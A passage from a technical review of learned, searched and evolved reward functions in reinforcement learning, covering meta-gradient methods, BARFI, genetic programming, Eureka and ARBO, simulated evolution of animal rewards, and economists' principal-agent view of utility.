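Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, tried to make the gradient account for longer-term effects. They trained a reward function over many lifetimes, each consisting of hundreds of episodes. The agent started each lifetime with a new random policy and a new task, so only the reward function carried over. The reward function was a recurrent network, which has memory, and it took everything that had happened so far in the lifetime as input. The agent learned only from this network's output, while the outer loop trained the network to increase the total objective reward over the lifetime.

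A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, which is too many to differentiate through. The program therefore cut off the meta-gradient after a small number of updates and used another network, V, to estimate the objective reward still to come:

$$G_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n})$$

Here τ is the history of the lifetime so far. An exploratory episode that earns nothing can still count as a success if V predicts that the agent will do better afterwards. The method still omits the bonus's direct effect on updates beyond the cut-off.

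They tested it in small grids, including one where the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for the whole lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight there in later episodes. A count-based bonus kept distracting agents after they had found the goal.

In another grid, the agent could collect object A, B or C. At the start of each lifetime, the program drew A's value from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward discouraged the agent from ever collecting B and led it to try A and C once each, then keep collecting the better one. When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster.

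The agents trained with hand-designed rewards had no experience from earlier lifetimes, so they unsurprisingly did worse. A better comparison is with RL², which also trains over many lifetimes but learns a recurrent policy. RL² agents did better than agents with the learned reward, which started from a random policy, because they already knew how to move around the grid.

The learned reward's advantage appeared when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. RL² then did badly, but new agents could still learn from the old reward function because it scored changes in the environment, not the actions that caused them. It also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for Q-learners, although it was trained with only policy gradient agents.

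This limits how far the optimal reward depends on the agent. A reward function that suits one learner can help a rather different one, at least if both start ignorant and need to explore the same kind of world. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether the old reward function was the best one for the new agents.

### Differentiating the end of learning

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, found a way to avoid storing the steps of learning. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent until its policy roughly stops changing, then calculates how that final policy would move if the reward changed. It takes a bonus written by the designer and learns how to combine it with the objective:

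$$r_\eta(s,a) = \eta_1(s,a) + \eta_2(s)\,r_{\text{obj}}(s,a) + \eta_3(s)\,r_{\text{bonus}}(s,a)$$

If the designer's bonus does harm, the outer loop can reduce η₃ to zero or make it negative.

Let Δ(θ, η) be the average update that the learning algorithm makes to policy θ under reward η. When learning has converged at θ*, this update is zero. If η changes slightly, θ* has to move so that the update stays at zero. Differentiating the equation Δ(θ*, η) = 0 gives

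$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \eta}.$$

This technique is called implicit differentiation. For example, if Δ = η − 2θ, learning stops at θ = η/2. The formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ × 1 = 1/2, the correct derivative, without any record of the learner's earlier updates. For a neural network, the matrix to be inverted would be very large, so BARFI approximates the result with a series. Its memory use is proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't depend on how many updates the agent makes. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version that stores the learning steps, and found that its memory and computing requirements grew with every update.

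The formula assumes that learning converges and that the matrix has an inverse, which may be only roughly true of a neural network. It also doesn't account for how long the agent took to learn, although designers often use a different reward to speed up learning. BARFI addresses this indirectly by also learning the agent's discount factor and penalising high discount factors. An agent that heavily discounts the future will behave well only if its reward gives feedback promptly.

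Adjusting the reward and discount factor can also correct a flaw in the learning algorithm. Many policy gradient algorithms discount later rewards but leave out a factor of γᵗ that should reduce the weight of later actions. The resulting updates aren't the gradient of any objective and can lead to poor policies. Gupta and colleagues prove that, if the reward function is flexible enough, some combination of reward and discount factor makes the flawed update equal to the correct one, but they don't prove that BARFI will find it.

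They tested BARFI with good and bad bonuses in two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In MountainCar, it has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to get out of a valley. The best possible scores are about 500 in CartPole and about 1 in MountainCar.

| Method | CartPole, helpful bonus | CartPole, harmful bonus | MountainCar, helpful bonus | MountainCar, partly helpful bonus |
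| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding the bonus to the objective | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In CartPole, BARFI did slightly worse than simply adding a helpful bonus, but it was the only method that did well in all four cases. The CartPole results for shaping look reversed because the bonuses rewarded particular actions. If each rewarded action has a potential of 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps choosing them receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, so shaping turns the bonus into a penalty. The 1999 theorem covers potentials for states, not actions, so these two scores are weak evidence against ordinary shaping.

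In a small grid, Gupta and colleagues offered a bonus of 50 for entering the central square and 100 for reaching the goal. An agent that adds these together may circle the centre forever. BARFI learned to penalise the centre. It also trained a simulated running robot successfully when they quadrupled the penalty for using its joints, while the methods that kept the quadrupled penalty failed to learn.

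### From learned rewards to learned update rules

All these methods can improve the bonus only after the agent earns some objective reward. If an agent in a maze never reaches the goal, its return is zero, and so is the meta-gradient. In the thesis that also covers the teacher-driven rewards, Devidze addressed this with a method in which the agent learns its own reward online and receives exploration bonuses.

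In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) instead keep the exploration rewards fixed. Their method makes several copies of a policy and trains each for a few updates on a different exploration reward. It then scores the copies on the objective and passes the gradient back through those updates to improve the original policy. The outer loop thus learns a good starting point for exploration rather than a reward. On tasks where objective reward is rare, the method did better than the other exploration methods they tried.

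Researchers are still working on learned rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* surveys current approaches, including PGRD, the 2018 meta-gradient method and BARFI. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) mathematically analyzes the two-level problem, in which the outer loop optimizes the reward's parameters and the inner loop optimizes the policy.

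A learned bonus changes one input to an update rule that people designed, but an outer loop can also learn the rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an early system that learned both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach much further. Agents using its rule learned to predict upcoming events such as large rewards and changes in the randomness of their own policy. Singh, who helped define the optimal reward problem, is one of the paper's co-authors.

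According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of that work, the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed ones on Atari games. It also worked in environments it had not been trained on, including the dungeon game *NetHack*, and a version trained on more varied environments performed even better. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point out that researchers have rarely compared ways of learning such algorithms.

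If a designer only wants a high score, learning the whole update rule looks more promising than learning a reward, since it gives the outer loop more to improve. But a learned update rule is harder to interpret. Researchers could plot the grid-world rewards to see which objects they encouraged the agent to collect, whereas an update rule may combine that knowledge with everything else that affects how the agent learns.

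## Searching for reward functions by evolution and by writing programs

Gradient ascent adjusts the numbers in a reward function, but it can't add a term or replace a sum with a product. Meta-gradient methods also have to differentiate through the agent's learning. Evolutionary search has neither restriction, because it treats training as a black box:

1. Propose a batch of reward functions.
2. Train a separate agent on each one.
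3. Score the trained agents on the designer's objective.
4. Keep the reward functions that led to the best scores, vary them to make a new batch, and return to step 2.

The search only requires a comparison of how well the agents did, so the objective can be as coarse as the result of a match. The drawback is the amount of computation, since each new candidate reward function normally means training another agent from scratch.

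### Evolving small programs

Elfwing and colleagues (2008) used a genetic algorithm, which evolves lists of numbers, to search for shaping rewards together with other learner settings. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted rewards that could change it. Such rewards would give the agent a different, easier problem whose solution also serves the original one.

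Niekum evolved these rewards as programs, using a system called PushGP. A Push program is a list of instructions that take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it. Consider this one:

*hungry, −1, ×, thirsty, −0.5, ×, +*

The program multiplies the hunger reading (1 or 0) by −1 and the thirst reading by −0.5, then adds the results, so an agent that is hungry but not thirsty gets −1. Genetic programming varies such programs by mutation, which changes a random piece, and crossover, which combines pieces of two programs. Almost any change produces a program that runs, but a small change can reverse what it rewards. For example, if a mutation deletes "thirsty", the program multiplies the hunger term by −0.5 and skips the addition because only one number is left on the stack, so being hungry now earns +0.5.

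The test was the Hungry-Thirsty world of Singh and colleagues, a 6×6 grid in which the agent should eat as much as possible but can't eat while thirsty. A drink quenches its thirst for one step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Food and water are in two of the four corners, and their locations change between lifetimes.

When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one outperformed both the fitness-based reward and the best reward that Singh and colleagues had found by brute force. Their search had tried only certain fixed values, while evolution could also reach any value in between. Adding the agent's position as an input slowed the search for about ten generations and then led to a slightly better reward. Adding two or four inputs of pure noise slowed the search relatively little, so the evolved programs apparently ignored them.

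Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, identified three cases where such a search should be most useful: environments that vary between lifetimes, environments that change within a lifetime, and short lifetimes. According to an entry on the paper in a genetic programming bibliography, the gain was statistically significant but slight in unchanging environments, and larger when the environment changed or lifetimes were short. The larger gain in short lifetimes fits the Fish-or-Bait results, where the reward mattered because the agent had too little time to learn from the objective.

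### Robots and capture the flag

Nearly a decade later, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the loop to four simulated robot tasks. They kept the terms of each task's standard reward, such as forward speed, penalties for moving the joints and for impacts, and a bonus for staying upright, and searched only for the weights. The objective was the distance travelled or the height reached. For each task they trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next weights.

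They also used the same training budget to tune the learner's settings, such as its learning rate, instead of the reward. With the learning algorithm SAC, tuning the reward worked better on all four tasks, and it did 489% better on the hardest, in which a humanoid had to travel as far as possible. With PPO, another standard algorithm, tuning the reward worked better on only two.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together, which avoided training each candidate from scratch. The agents played capture the flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. The team that brings the other team's flag back to its own base more often wins. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because they received just one result for thousands of actions.

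Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. It learned from these rewards, while the outer loop compared agents only by how likely they were to win. From time to time, a weaker agent copied a stronger one's network, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before the next change.

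The rewards changed over 450,000 games. At first, one of the agents' largest rewards was for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. The finished agents won more often than strong human players. Agents that used the game's own points as rewards stayed below that level. They also lacked other features of the new design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolving the rewards.

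Inheriting networks greatly reduces the computation the search needs, but the final table suits an agent that has already learned under earlier tables and might not be a good reward for an untrained agent. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the search as greedy. Like the 2018 meta-gradient method, it can discard a reward whose benefits take a long time to appear.

### Language models write the reward

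Random mutation wastes many training runs on reward functions that a programmer would reject at a glance. Language models can propose more sensible ones. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked it for a reward function in Python. They state the problem almost as Singh and colleagues do, except that the reward function is code.

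Eureka prompts a language model for 16 reward functions at a time, trains an agent on each and keeps the one whose agent scores best on the task. It then gives the model that function's code and a log of how the task score and each term of the reward changed during training, and prompts it for 16 revisions. The log can show, for example, that a term never changed and so taught the agent nothing. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates.

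In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object. The first draft of the reward function added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so moving the fingers away increased the reward. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer, and other revisions made the rotation term steeper and added a penalty based on rotation speed.

On 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the rewards written by the tasks' expert designers 24 times, and the average improvement was 52% on a normalized scale. Removing the log of individual reward terms lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks used to test this. Revising rewards also worked better than generating the same number of first drafts. Many of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but still performed much better.

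The learner's settings suited the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage in the comparison. But Eureka tested 400 candidate rewards on the same score used in the comparison, and the experts may have tried far fewer. Ma and colleagues retrained with each winning reward five times for the final results, which should limit the effect of lucky runs.

Later systems mostly changed how the search uses past results. *REvolve* keeps a population of reward functions, RF-Agent builds a search tree, and R\* alternates between changing the code's structure and tuning its numbers. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Beyond Scripted Search*. They examined runs of a tree search and found that 77% of candidates did not improve on the best reward so far and were never used in a later prompt.

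Their system, ARBO, runs the language model as an agent with access to files. The agent can inspect every earlier reward, score, training curve and error message, and it keeps notes on what went wrong. A fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh. The agent cannot access the scoring program.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with Eureka, the three systems above and ShinkaEvolve, a general tool for evolving programs. All six used the same language model and tried up to 128 rewards on each of ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Agents trained on ARBO's best rewards had an average success rate of 92%, compared with 79% for Eureka and between 64% and 74% for the other four, all newer than Eureka. Agents trained directly on success, the designer's objective, reached only 1.4%.

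In a simulated power grid, agents trained on ARBO's reward kept the power on through more four-week tests than agents trained with any other method. ShinkaEvolve's agents completed a few tests, and the other methods' agents completed none. On traffic light control, where the objective gives feedback at every step, all the methods did about equally well. ARBO also depends on a capable language model. It performed poorly with two weaker models, and with one of them it gained almost nothing.

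Other researchers let the language model change more than the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search over the reward and the agent's observations together, and *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies *REvolve*'s method to the learner's update rule. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides a task into short subtasks, because reward code for a whole task tends to be complicated and need a lot of search or human feedback.

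### The price of a search

| Search | Agents trained for one task |
| --- | --- |
| Faust and colleagues | Up to 1,000 |
| Eureka | 400 |
| ARBO and its rivals | 72 to 128 |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 30, which inherit each other's networks |

Language models have reduced the number of candidates, but each one still needs a training run. In the robot-hand tasks of Li and colleagues, a run took about an hour on average, so 128 candidates took about 128 hours of training, some of it in parallel. ARBO's language model also read about 177,000 tokens (pieces of text) per candidate, compared with about 4,000 for Eureka.

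These results don't show strong mitigation, because the agents that learned from success alone had one training run, not 128. Li and colleagues didn't test whether more training would have helped these agents. It might not have helped them much, since they hardly ever succeeded and so had little to learn from.

### Lucky runs and narrow winners

A reward function's score from one training run can be badly wrong. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents on the same reward in a small puzzle world, changing only the random seed. Eight of the agents completed between 85% and 92% of their late training episodes, and the other two completed only 11% to 12%. In a search that trained one agent per candidate, this reward would have had a one-in-five chance of looking like a failure.

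Li and colleagues trained one agent per candidate, using the same random seed for every method. They report the highest success rate reached in each search, so the rates are probably too high for all six methods because of the winner's curse that Metoyer described. The gap between ARBO and Eureka may be real, but its size is uncertain.

The best reward from a search may also suit only the learner used in that search. For the humanoid, Faust and colleagues found a reward for SAC that weighted speed almost three times as heavily as impacts. Their best reward for PPO gave speed less than a quarter of the weight of impacts. The theory of optimal rewards predicts such a difference, though some of it could be chance, since many combinations of weights may work almost equally well.

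A reward found by search can also depend on details of the simulator. Metoyer's search found a reward that failed once the environment contained an action that reset its counters, and a physical robot will differ from its simulation in ways that were not tested during the search. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, addresses this by also varying the simulator's physics during training.

### A score worth searching for

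The search will find whatever raises the outer score. When Faust and colleagues used it to maximize the standard return in a standing-up task, the resulting agent stood up fully, then kept falling over and getting up again. Ma and colleagues had people describe in words what was wrong with a running humanoid, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait to that of the runner with the best score, so the original score had left out something people cared about.

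An outer score can also be correct but too coarse. Faust and colleagues point out that if the score for standing up counted only reaching a height of about 1.4 metres, sitting up and rising to one knee would both count as failures. Few of their agents reached that height, so the search would have had almost no basis for preferring one reward to another. They used the height itself as the score, which favours a reward that gets the agent to its knees over one that leaves it on the floor.

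When designers have no numerical score, *REvolve* (2024) can compute one from human feedback. Triantafyllidis and colleagues instead had a model that understands images compare videos of the agents in pairs. The model's choices matched the true success rates in 94% of comparisons that weren't ties. In ten of the eleven cases where it labeled a task as solved, the reward passed a check with several training runs.

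When these judgements were based on one episode per agent, a successful agent ranked first in only 16 of 30 trials. With three episodes per agent, a successful agent ranked first every time. When the researchers replaced the paired comparisons with a single judgement of all the agents, the system stopped early and declared an unsolved task complete.

They did not tell the judge what the task was, so it had to infer from the videos what success would look like. As they acknowledge, the same behaviour can fit several objectives. The judge usually inferred the right one in these puzzles, which involve keys, locked doors and treasure chests, but a designer with a less conventional objective couldn't rely on it to do so.

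### Search or gradient

| | Search without derivatives | Gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it can change | The numbers and structure of a program | The numbers in a fixed formula or network |
| What it needs | A ranking of trained agents | A derivative, or an estimate of one |
| Agents trained | Usually dozens to hundreds | Often one, whose reward improves as it learns |
| Slow benefits of a reward | Counted, if each agent trains to the end | Often missed, if the gradient covers few updates |
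| If no agent scores anything | It can still try very different rewards | The gradient is usually zero |
| The result | Often short, readable code | Often a network that is hard to read |

The two approaches could complement each other, with a language model choosing the terms of the reward and a numerical method setting their weights. R\* already does roughly this, although it tunes the numbers without following the gradient of the task score. In the test by Li and colleagues, R\* had the lowest average success rate of the six methods, but they had to rebuild it from its published description, so the original might have done better.

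## Fitness and reward in simulated evolution

Researchers have also used these two loops to model how animals evolved their rewards. Fitness takes the place of the designer's objective, natural selection is the outer loop, and learning during an animal's lifetime is the inner loop.

Fitness is a score for a whole life, such as the number of offspring an animal leaves. The animal can't learn from this score because it isn't complete until the animal dies. The animal learns only from reward, which arrives during life. A meal produces a reward within moments, although its effect on the number of descendants may take years to appear. Selection acts on reward functions indirectly, through behavior. Animals whose reward functions lead them to leave more offspring pass those functions on to more of the next generation.

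### Inheriting an evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built an early simulation of this kind. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees to shelter in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose its moves, and the evaluation network rated its current situation with a single number. Both came from the creature's parents, but only the action network changed during life. The learning signal was the change in the rating:

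$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is what the creature senses at time t and E is the evaluation network. Learning made a move more likely if the rating rose after it and less likely if the rating fell. A creature whose network gave nearby plants a high rating therefore received a positive signal for each step towards one. A creature whose network gave carnivores a high rating learned to approach them and was likely to die before it could pass the network on.

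Singh and colleagues point out that this simulation evolves secondary rewards. The inherited rating measures how promising a situation is, which most reinforcement learning agents have to learn.

Populations that both learned and evolved outlived the others, but Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of population. Each trial ended when every creature was dead or after 2,000 steps.

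| Population | Mean survival (steps) |
| --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Populations that both learned and evolved still did best, but adding evolution to learning gained only 60 steps, and populations that only evolved did worse than those that moved at random. The 2,000-step limit may hide some of evolution's benefit, since evolution needs many generations and 479 of the populations with both abilities were still alive at the end. The learner's design mattered more than evolution in these trials. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of weighted rules, populations that only learned survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural populations that both learned and evolved.

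### Hunger and thirst

Each reward function in the 2009 experiments by Singh and colleagues is a short list of numbers, which makes the difference between fitness and reward easier to see. The first experiment uses the Hungry-Thirsty world, where Niekum later evolved his reward programs. The food and water stay in the same two corners throughout an agent's life.

Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness, so fitness is effectively the number of times the agent eats. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, so it has to keep walking between the food and the water.

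The agent is a Q-learner that lives for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They tried several learning and exploration rates with each function and kept its best result. This was the best reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
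| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues compared it with fitness-based rewards, which have one value for being hungry and another for not being hungry, regardless of thirst. Many reward functions did better than the best of these throughout the agent's life. Fitness-based rewards that gave 0 for hunger did very badly. They suggest this is because these rewards have no negative values, which would have made the agent explore more.

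The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference is between the two numbers in the top row. Thirst lowers its reward by −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, and performance peaked sharply at about 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but rewarded this so heavily that it didn't eat often enough.

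A Q-learning agent could in principle learn to drink without a thirst penalty, since drinking makes later meals possible. But the value of a meal would first have to spread back through the Q-table, along the whole route from the food to the water. With the penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

The bottom row gives the agent twice as much reward for being thirsty after a meal as for not being thirsty. This difference probably means little, because the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty and can't control whether thirst returns on that step.

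### Playing with empty boxes

In the second experiment, the same grid contains two boxes in different corners. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step. The agent can eat only on that step, because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes.

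They ran the experiment in two versions. In the constant version, lives lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the delayed version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. Singh and colleagues list the best reward functions in their longer paper:

| Situation | Constant food | Delayed food |
| --- | --- | --- |
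| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The rewards in both columns favour opening a box, whether or not the agent gets to eat. With delayed food, a hungry agent gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so it spends the first 10,000 steps learning where the boxes are and how to open them. When the food appears, it starts eating at close to its full rate. The best fitness-based reward gives the agent −0.01 at each of the first 10,000 steps, whatever it does, so the agent has to learn about the boxes after the food appears.

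The best reward also made agents run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes less time, so agents get more food by using both than by waiting at one. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited at one box.

Potential-based shaping would be a poor substitute for this reward, because its effect fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues note that a shaping bonus for handling boxes would help only if its effect lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

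Singh and colleagues compare the behaviour in the first half to play, which psychologists would call intrinsically motivated. The experiment shows that selection for eating alone can favour a reward for manipulating objects. It doesn't show how readily this would happen in nature, because they made the state of the boxes available to the reward function and chose how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile.

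### What reward captures and what learning captures

Singh and colleagues propose that, in general, the evolved reward captures what is the same in every environment the species encounters, while the values an agent learns capture what is particular to its own environment. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, thirst always prevents eating, so the evolved reward includes a penalty for being thirsty. The location of the water changes from life to life, so each agent has to learn it.

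The agent's own limits are also the same in every environment, so the evolved reward can make up for them too.

These experiments illustrate the hypothesis more than they test it. The reward functions could not depend on the agent's position, so they could not encode where the water was. Niekum's search allowed position as an input, but adding it improved the evolved reward only slightly. Even that small gain may fit the hypothesis, because food and water were always in corners.

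### Evolution without a fitness function

Singh and colleagues gave their search a fitness function, but nothing in nature scores each life and selects the best. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which selection happens only through reproduction and death. The creatures gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, though the risk of death also rises with age.

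A child starts with an untrained neural network and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function:

$$r = w_{\text{food}} \times (\text{food eaten}) + 0.01 \times w_{\text{move}} \times (\text{force used})$$

Both weights began near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. The food weight became positive in every run, usually above 4. They had expected the movement weight to become negative, since movement uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two.

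They suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns, which haven't eaten yet and so have no other reason to explore, even though it wastes energy later. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Mutation alone also spreads the weights widely over time, so five runs aren't enough to tell how much of the split came from selection.

The result also depended on how hard food was to get. In a smaller world with the same food supply, creatures ate more than four times as much, and neither weight changed much. Even creatures with poor rewards could survive there, so selection was weak. When the food kept moving from one corner to another, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, although food was about as scarce as in the original world.

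Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food. Its reward weight ranged from negative to positive when the food was less nutritious, and was positive in most runs even when the food was poisonous and cost energy. The creatures survived because their reward for normal food was larger. An evolved reward for something therefore doesn't show that it is good for the organism. Selection may have fixed only the most important part of the reward function, while the rest varied by chance.

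### Passing on experience

If reward captures what stays the same, it becomes a liability when the world changes faster than selection can follow. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested a faster way to change it, called RULE, in which a mother's experience alters the rewards she passes on. For each kind of reward, such as the reward for eating, her child inherits the weight

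$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{mother}} + \beta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(A - E(\tau)\big)$$

where A is how much reward of that kind she has collected so far and E(τ) is how much she expected to collect by her age τ. If she has collected more than expected, the weight rises by a small step β, and if less, it falls by β. She also passes on an adjusted expectation.

The rule applies whether or not an activity was useful. A mother who has collected many worthless objects passes on a greater reward for collecting them. But if collecting them leaves less time to eat and mate, mothers who collect fewer will have more children, and the average reward for collecting them will fall. All the creatures share one policy and keep training it, so each birth slightly changes what the whole population learns. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

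The main test involved useless coins, each of which at first gave a reward of 0.3, the same as the weight on food eaten. Bailey then steadily increased the supply until collecting coins left too little time for anything else. Without RULE, all 80 populations died out, including those that kept learning and whose bodies evolved. With RULE and no evolution of bodies, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

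Bailey also changed what the coins did. When they provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for coins rose to the maximum of 1 and the reward for ordinary food fell. When the coins were mildly poisonous and their number grew slowly, 9 of 12 populations learned to avoid them in time. When they were more poisonous and their number grew faster, all 12 populations died out.

This is good evidence that a population can need new rewards as well as new behaviour. The evidence that mothers should pass on their experience is weaker. In the populations without RULE, evolution could change body size and lifespan but not the reward weights. Bailey didn't test random mutation of those weights, the method Kanagawa and Doya used, so ordinary selection might also have removed the reward for coins, though perhaps too slowly.

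### Rewarding fitness directly

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and made fitness itself the reward. They argue that evolving a reward function is expensive and that the target keeps moving. As other creatures learn and evolve, the behaviour that leaves the most descendants changes, and the best reward changes with it. They therefore reward each agent for the copies of its genes that exist in the population:

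$$r_t^i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(g^i, g^j)$$

Here k is the fraction of genes that agents i and j share. An agent receives 1 per step for itself, so if it lives alongside one child that shares half its genes and one stranger that shares none, it receives 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 per step. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies discounted. The software estimates this reward from the prospects of the agent's surviving relatives.

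Five families of agents learned from this reward in a grid world where they could gather food, reproduce and attack each other. At first they attacked everyone, including relatives, but later they learned to recognise and spare their kin. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food, which made the families larger. An agent rewarded only for its own survival would have had no reason to do this.

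Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Metoyer used. Their method produced larger populations, and its families quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction when the two shared a world. But CMA-ES evolved the agents' policies directly, so this comparison doesn't show that rewarding fitness is better than evolving a reward.

Abrantes and colleagues' success with a fitness-aligned reward seems to conflict with the Hungry-Thirsty and boxes experiments, where fitness-based rewards did worse. One likely reason for the difference is that members of a family share a policy that improves over many simulated lifetimes, whereas each agent in the earlier experiments had to learn everything in one. An agent with more time to learn has less need to be rewarded for intermediate steps. Even so, for several results, including the one with the self-sacrificing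 elders, Abrantes and colleagues used a version of their reward that gave more frequent feedback. They say that in the harder of their two worlds they did this to speed up training. They also acknowledge that a reward aligned with fitness isn't guaranteed to be the best one for producing it.

Rewarding fitness directly therefore makes sense in a simulation that can count genes and carry learning over from one life to the next. It avoids the extra computation of the outer loop, and the reward can't drift towards favouring poison. Animals can't use this method because they can't count copies of their genes and must learn much of what they know within a single life. Economic models of evolved utility assume similar limits on what an organism can know.

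## Why economists think evolution gave organisms utilities other than fitness

Economists describe people as maximising *utility*, a number that ranks outcomes by how much a person wants them. They usually take the utility function as given, but a few have asked how natural selection would have shaped it. These economists borrow a model of a firm whose owner can't watch the manager at work, and so writes a contract that pays for results. In their analogy, nature is the owner, or "principal", the organism is the manager, or "agent", and the utility function is the contract. Utility corresponds to the agent reward, and fitness to the designer's objective. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, trace the analogy to a 1994 book by the game theorist Ken Binmore.

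The contract is a metaphor for natural selection acting on inherited utility functions.

### Why have a utility function at all?

An animal with a fixed response to every situation would not need preferences. Robson and Robalino explain when fixed responses fail, using the example of a forager that chooses which food to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, natural selection could fix the best routine. If the chances change too quickly for that, the animal can still use what it observes, but it needs a utility function that ranks diets by their effect on its rate of reproduction. The animal inherits the value of each diet and works out for itself where to find the food. This is the division between evolved reward and learning that Singh and colleagues proposed.

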